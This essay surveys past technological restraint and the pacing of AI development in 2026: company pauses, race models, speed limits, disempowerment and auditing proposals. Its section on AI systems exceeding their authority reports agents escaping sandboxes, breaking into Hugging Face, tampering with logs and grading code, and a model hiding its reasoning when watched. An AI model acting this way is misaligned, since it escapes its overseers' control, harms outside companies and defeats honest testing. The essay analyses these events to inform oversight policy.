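The controls failed because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, foreign companies could write their own, and online shops needed secure payments. To comply with the rules, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into the export versions of their products. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

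### What makes restraint last

The longest-lasting restraints left people with another way to get most of what they wanted. CFCs, supersonic flight and nuclear power all had substitutes, and even biological weapons had one for countries with nuclear weapons. It also helps if others can detect violations. Scientists can measure a banned gas from another continent, but they could not see inside a Soviet laboratory. Restraint is easier when production needs a few large and expensive facilities, because a government can find a nuclear reactor more easily than a copy of the encryption program PGP. Penalties and payments can also change incentives, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and fund did.

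Six cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since the clearest success met all of them. None of the successes involved giving up a decisive advantage with no substitute, the case that Vinge and Barnett and colleagues have in mind. But the historical record may make restraint look rarer than it is, because technologies abandoned at the planning stage leave few traces.

Few of these restraints have permanently prevented a technology. Austria kept nuclear power off its own territory but had no effect on its development elsewhere. The American ban on supersonic flight over land delayed the technology, and new companies are now trying again. The Montreal Protocol redirected an industry, and redirection seems to last best because it leaves fewer people with a reason to cheat. But redirection can need correcting. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful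 greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if it eventually arrives. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. They met the following year at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions, and most of the research resumed under rules based on them. The pause changed how biologists did the work, though it prevented nothing permanently. In Barnett and colleagues' stream analogy, only the final outcome matters, so they cannot count the pause as a success.

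How long a society can delay a technology depends on how fast the adopters pull ahead. In the example of the ten countries, the tenth grew 2 percentage points faster than the other nine and took 112 years to outproduce them combined. If the technology accelerated its own improvement and the advantage reached 20 points, this would take about 12 years, slightly less than the 13 years governments took to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

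## Who controls the pace of AI development?

Control over AI can fail in two ways. Companies and governments may be unable to slow or redirect the industry, or AI systems may exceed the authority people have given them. In 2026 individual companies slowed down for weeks at a time, but nobody slowed the industry as a whole. Several AI systems exceeded their authority, and in the best-known case days passed before anyone noticed.

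### Why nobody wants to slow down first

A company that holds back a model gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every company could therefore agree that a slowdown would make AI safer and still refuse to go first. Two companies' safety policies now take competitors into account. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead.

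Companies can reason this way without being reckless. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* illustrated this with rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company leads, and 60 per cent if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But several companies can each believe this about themselves, and they can't all be the safest. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 per cent whoever led, they would all prefer it, but none could bring it about alone.

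Governments reason about each other in much the same way. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up.

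The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players each choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but having fewer chips does not make it stop.

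The model has only two players and four quantities, so it can't predict what Beijing would do. But it suggests that Trump's slogan is harmful in itself, because the more a country expects to gain from winning, the less room there is for an agreement. It also suggests that sharing evidence about accidents could do more to achieve a joint pause than export controls would.

### What the companies held back

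Despite this pressure, the two leading companies slowed down four times in four months.

| Start (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | What a rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, a few weeks for the second | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
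| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards, with no date given | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Anthropic later suspended public releases of new frontier models |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

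OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitor them more widely. Early in September it released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind much of the concern. The pause had not settled whether Astra was ready. According to Rodriguez, outside testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

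Calls to "pace the frontier", including an open letter of that name, were circulating by then. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Unlike racing drivers, who are all bound by that rule, AI companies had no formal agreement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

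On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to improve capabilities more slowly, though not to stop training models, and he thought an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

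Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Like Anthropic, its rivals had accepted inspection, which puts them at little disadvantage in the race, but they hadn't accepted a limit on speed.

The American government did not impose a slowdown either. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The government was also planning to vet powerful models before their release, so its position was closer to accepting some checks without a slowdown than to refusing all control.

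Amodei announced Anthropic's own six-week delay on 30 November. StanislavKrym quotes him calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

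A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of initial training and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. The staff transfers are some evidence that the slowdown was real, but outsiders can't measure how much progress Anthropic gave up.

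Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the article, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate and mostly distrusts the companies. Both could be right, since a company may benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else. The article also reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other good news about the shares came out that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the slowdown, but they didn't sell heavily in response to it.

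People outside the AI industry have blocked some of its data centres. In 2025, after local opposition, Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis and Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, reported that year that opponents had blocked American projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. The opponents mostly objected to noise, water use or the loss of farmland, not to the pace of AI. Companies can also build elsewhere, as Microsoft intended to do, so local refusals more often relocate computing power than reduce it.

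These cases count against the claim that nobody can slow AI development, but they also show how little one company can do alone. Earlier cases of restraint also depended on more than one party, and they lasted longest when the parties could detect cheating and had less reason to cheat.

### How much would a speed limit slow?

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on improving later ones. Safety work can continue during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially about 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and investors.

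The waiting period sets a minimum generation time for the loop, so by Ord's theorem it rules out infinite growth by a finite date. But a 14-day period would still allow 26 turns of the loop a year if training took no time. If each turn doubled algorithmic efficiency, efficiency would rise about 67-millionfold in a year. A 60-day period would allow six turns, or a 64-fold rise, and a 90-day period would allow four, or a 16-fold rise.

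At present the effect is smaller, because training takes months. A 14-day wait lengthens a 90-day cycle by about 16 per cent, while a 90-day wait doubles it. The shorter wait is therefore more useful as a precedent than as a way to slow development. It also leaves a gap, because researchers can keep using the previous model, and improvements to the tools around a model may not count as a new model.

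OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest that the test for crossing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

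They favour measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, whereas Amodei wants Congress to let a regulator block dangerous models.

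Observer favors slowing only the release of new models, not their development, much as drug companies may test compounds that they can't yet sell. This would protect customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, because companies can use a model for their own research before releasing it.

### When AI systems exceed their authority

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents coordinated, gained unauthorised access to the Internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with records of what they had done. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that several days passed before anyone discovered it. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a test in which Anthropic's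 Claude left a supposedly sealed environment and reached the systems of three real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute found further unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

These incidents show that containment can fail repeatedly, even at the companies with the most experience of it, but not that AI has escaped human control in general. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers and tried to break into the program that was grading them, which looks more like cheating in an exam than trying to become independent. The incidents also led OpenAI to use the control it had. It slowed its training after July, and paused again in September when another model got round its safeguards and reached the Internet.

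That might be harder with a system that had copied itself onto computers its developer didn't own, because shutting down the developer's own machines would no longer stop it. Amodei warned in September that capable, misaligned agents might build persistent networks of hijacked computers within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has unusually good access to the evidence, but the July incident doesn't establish his forecast, because the agents hadn't shown that they could survive a determined effort to remove them.

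Testing may also become less informative. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. A model that obeys only when observed would still pass tests of obedience.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, links misbehaving systems to the race between companies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution because they vary, developers copy features from successful systems into new ones, and the systems that win customers or military contracts spread. Selection would then favour behaviour that gets results, including deception and the pursuit of power, over scruples that hinder them. This could happen much faster than in biology, since developers can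 produce and discard many versions of a system in the time an animal takes to grow up.

He doubts that the forces that make people cooperate would protect us. People often help those who can help them in return, for example, but a far more capable AI might need nothing that people could offer. This outcome could come about even if no developer wanted it, because a company that insisted on scrupulous systems would lose ground to one that didn't.

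One reply is that developers can select against bad behaviour, as dog breeders select against biting, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất* that the model had fallen short of the company's standard. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

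But customers want an agent that doesn't give up, so the market rewards part of what made the model risky. Hendrycks' argument from natural selection is most persuasive where the bad trait is hard to detect or comes with a useful one. It is weaker where developers can resist the market pressure because they can test for the trait and have agreed not to sell systems that have it.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

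In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how people could lose control even if AI never disobeys them. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can neglect people with little harm to themselves. People would still have votes and legal rights, but less power to defend them.

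States that live on oil revenue are a rough parallel. A government that can pay its officials and army from oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments have been slow to share power. A state that drew most of its income from automated companies, and used AI for policing and administration, might need its citizens even less. Losses of human influence could also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer needed workers could spend their wealth on changing laws and public opinion.

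OpenAI accepts part of this argument. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman think that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. Some AI developers may not object to losing control. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions an Axios report that a group of Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, disputed Axios' reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

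Kulveit and his colleagues have little direct evidence for their theory, because no society has yet automated enough work to test it. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, though it had strong institutions before it found any. Past automation is only partly reassuring. Factories replaced many craftsmen but needed huge numbers of other workers, who could strike, while the theory concerns machines that would leave people without that bargaining power. If the theory is right, making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because the systems could still make everyone except their owners unnecessary.

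### Slow adoption as a form of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with both accounts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to be slow, since their mistakes can do serious harm and they answer to regulators.

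Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people keep control by deciding what AI may do. An organisation can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor it, require approval for important actions and install automatic cut-offs. These measures don't require the system to have perfect values. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that cautious companies always lose out to competitors. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo kept expanding while less careful rivals suffered setbacks after accidents.

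Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. Companies found faults, delayed products and improved their security, as other industries do after accidents. But the July agents broke out during a test, before OpenAI had offered them to anybody, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented this. AI laboratories also adopt their own products unusually quickly, because they know the tools, do most of their work on computers and don't need approval from an outside institution such as a hospital. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore limit AI's effect on the economy for years while AI research sped up.

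The slowness of political institutions may also be a danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Narayanan and Kapoor count on institutions to limit what AI does, while Amodei fears that AI will change before institutions can respond. Their disagreement is largely about whether the most important uses of AI will be in society or inside the laboratories.

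### If AI takes over the research

In mid-2026, people still played a large part in AI research. Zitong Yang, a researcher whom Schlak interviewed, said that people choose which part of the code an AI should improve and have to check the results, because models often can't judge their own work. The office politics of dividing up computing power also seems harder to automate than programming, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*.

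As AI does more of the work, people may lose the knowledge they need to make good decisions, even if they keep the right to make them. Pachocki warns in Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA* that researchers are gradually losing the ability to follow the progress of models that other models helped make. Chan and his co-authors add that people who no longer do research have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the skill to fix them.

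Chan and his co-authors calculate that if AI did all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. A laboratory couldn't hire human reviewers that quickly, so AI would have to check most of AI's work. Nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable, and a misaligned system might pass its faults on to its successors.

Automation would also weaken a check that mattered in 2026, which is employees' ability to refuse to work, resign or tell the public what they have seen. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September because he didn't want to help build superintelligence, and Știrile ProTV reports that his comments and a colleague's drew more than 150 million views. A company that depended on AI for its research would have fewer people to persuade and fewer who could expose it.

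In one respect, however, automated research would be easier to stop than human research. AI systems doing research need large data centres, which their owners can switch off, whereas scientists can take their knowledge to another company or country. The owners would keep this control only as long as the systems stayed in those data centres and the owners knew when to act.

### Seeing inside the laboratories

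Chan and his co-authors therefore want governments to learn more about automated research before trying to control it. They propose that companies report the same set of measurements to governments and outside auditors. Some measurements, such as how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, would help predict an intelligence explosion. Others, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes and the speed at which algorithms improve, would help detect one. Companies would also report how they decide to use new models internally, how they supervise them, and any incidents.

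Written risk reports alone may not be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company determined to game one could do so easily. Chan et al. suggest that governments might require independent tests before a company uses a model internally, or place auditors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants.

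A common objection to limits on the speed of AI development is that violations would be hard to detect. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building who could see the training records would know the difference.

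Anthropic voluntarily agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. According to UNN, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with AI's help. Without METR's evaluation, the public would have had to rely on the company's own figures. But thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A law could specify what access evaluators must get and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

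Chan and his co-authors list several options for limits. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, or restrict how much capabilities may rise within a given period. They could arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs in an emergency, and require companies to run the riskiest systems on computers with no outside connection. Countries could share incident reports and develop ways to verify an agreement before anyone signs it.

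Chan and his co-authors acknowledge that these powers carry their own risks. A government could use badly written rules to slow every company except one it favoured. Using these powers might also delay useful medicines. An emergency pause would come too late if officials first had to debate who could order it. Chan and his co-authors want governments to settle such questions in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking.
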